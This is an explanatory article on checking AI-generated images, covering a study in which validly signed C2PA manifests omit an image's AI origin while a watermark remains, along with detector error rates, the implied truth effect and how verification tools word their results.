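Signed metadata and a watermark on the same image can conflict. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, researchers generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and added a PixelSeal watermark to identify them as AI output. They signed each image with two manifests. One recorded that an AI model had created the image. The other recorded only that a program called PhotoEditor had edited it, and omitted the field that would have disclosed the AI origin.

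Both sets of manifests were cryptographically valid. The researchers didn't have to forge a signature, because C2PA doesn't require a signer to disclose that an image came from AI. PixelSeal's decoder still read 99.9 per cent of the watermark's bits on average, since signing doesn't change the pixels.

The researchers then submitted three versions of one of the images to the public Content Credentials Verify tool. For the version without a manifest, the tool reported no credentials. For the one with the honest manifest, it identified the image as AI-generated and named the model. For the one with the misleading manifest, it displayed the image as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The tool showed a warning that the issuer of the researchers' home-made certificate was unfamiliar, but a certificate from a trusted issuer would not trigger that warning.

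The two signals may both be true, since a person can edit an AI-generated picture, but the manifest misleads by omission. This could also happen without intent to deceive. Suppose a social network strips the manifest from an AI image but leaves the watermark. Someone downloads the image, brightens it in an editor that supports C2PA and exports it with a new manifest. The editor has no earlier manifest to copy, and C2PA doesn't require it to look for a watermark.

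The researchers also tested whether the watermark would survive processing before the misleading manifest was added:

| Processing before signing | Bits read correctly in the worst image |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| JPEG at quality 80 | 97.3% |
| 10 per cent crop, then resizing to the original dimensions | 90.2% |
| Simulated screenshot | 90.6% |

All of the images stayed above the study's detection threshold of 75 per cent. But the researchers signed the images after processing them, so each manifest matched its file. If a platform compresses an image that is already signed, the manifest is lost or no longer matches, and the valid-looking conflict is lost too. The results therefore apply to images that someone edits and then signs, and don't show that the conflict survives an upload.

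*Authenticated Contradictions* proposes checking both signals together:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence from either signal |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI, but no signed history |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The signals agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | Conflict |

This method classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with a conflict. All the files came from the same 500 pictures, and the researchers knew the payload they were looking for. An outside checker would need access to each company's detector, and any errors those detectors make carry over into the results. If a news archive ran TrustMark-Q's own detector on 10,000 genuine signed photographs, a 2.6 per cent error rate would produce about 260 false conflicts.

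The study calls the third case, a valid manifest without a watermark, "Authenticated Content". That name is risky because the category also includes AI images whose manifests correctly record their origin but whose watermarks have faded or never existed. A checker should read the manifest before using such a label.

Checking signals one after another can miss a conflict between them. In the procedure Young and colleagues describe, a checker who finds a valid manifest with a matching hash doesn't need to look for a watermark. The manifest and hash are enough to confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but they don't show whether the signer left out the picture's AI origin.

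A watermark can be read correctly and still mislead. Young and colleagues describe someone who uses an AI tool to make one trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool watermarks the result, and a simple checker then reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified. A viewer may conclude that the whole scene is fake. A manifest can prevent this by showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the area that changed. Google's help page addresses the same problem by saying that AI created or edited "all or part" of the image.

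### How people read content without a label

Labels can also change how people judge the content around them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), people who saw warnings on some false news headlines rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. A second experiment found the same pattern in which headlines people would consider sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

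AI labels resemble the warnings in these experiments because they single out one kind of content. People who get used to seeing them may assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine. They would often be wrong, since platforms labelled only 61 per cent of the fresh AI uploads in the September test. But the headline experiments were about whether content was true, not whether AI made it, so they don't show how large the effect would be for pictures.

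Young and colleagues predict that as people see more content with provenance information, they may become sceptical of content without it. They call for research into how people respond to a mixture of the two. People who film human rights abuses on devices that can't sign their recordings would have the most to lose.

In the same feed, one viewer might trust a video because it has no AI label, while another distrusts it because it has no credentials. Neither learns anything from the missing label unless they know how reliably the platform adds it.

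### How to word the result

A tool's wording determines which of these mistakes a user is most likely to make:

| Wording | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Not AI" | Easy to understand | Wrong for every AI image without a readable mark |
| "No signal found" | True whenever the check worked | Many users may take it to mean "not AI" |
| "No SynthID watermark found. This tool can't recognise most other generators." | States what the tool checked | Takes longer to read, and needs updating as companies join |
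| "Origin unknown" | Doesn't suggest that the file is genuine | Would appear on most files, so users may ignore it |
| "16 per cent chance of AI" | Shows the remaining uncertainty | Depends on figures that nobody knows for a particular file |
| No message | Keeps the screen simple | Makes a failed check look like an unmarked file |

In the example with 1,000 images, the label "not AI" would be wrong for 138 images if 90 per cent of signals survived, and for 282 if 10 per cent did. "No signal found" would be right every time, but the report still needs to explain what the tool looked for, because readers could otherwise assume it checked for every possible sign of AI.

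Young and colleagues suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. They examined 60 combinations of manifest, watermark and fingerprint results for media that a company had signed, marked and registered. Of these, 20 gave high confidence, 28 gave low confidence and 12 supported no conclusion.

This standard would exclude many watermarks that survive an upload. In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the manifest in the file is valid. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. Compressing a file changes its hash, so a compressed copy gets low confidence even if its watermark is readable.

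Such strictness makes sense for a claim that the file is exactly what the company signed. It is unnecessary for the weaker claim that an AI tool generated or edited the picture, because a watermark with a very low false-positive rate can support that claim by itself. A checking tool could report "AI watermark found" and "This copy differs from the signed original" as separate results.

Young and colleagues recommend giving investigators access to weaker results that the public doesn't see. For artefact detectors, they advise against disclosing confidence scores even to trusted partners, because an attacker could use the scores to adjust a fake until it evades detection. Withholding this information also prevents honest users from distinguishing a file that narrowly missed detection from one with no trace.

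They also point out that a more accurate detector can make its remaining errors more harmful, because people trust its results more. Users soon learn to look for other evidence if a detector misses half of all fakes, but if it misses only one in a hundred, they may accept that one as genuine without checking.
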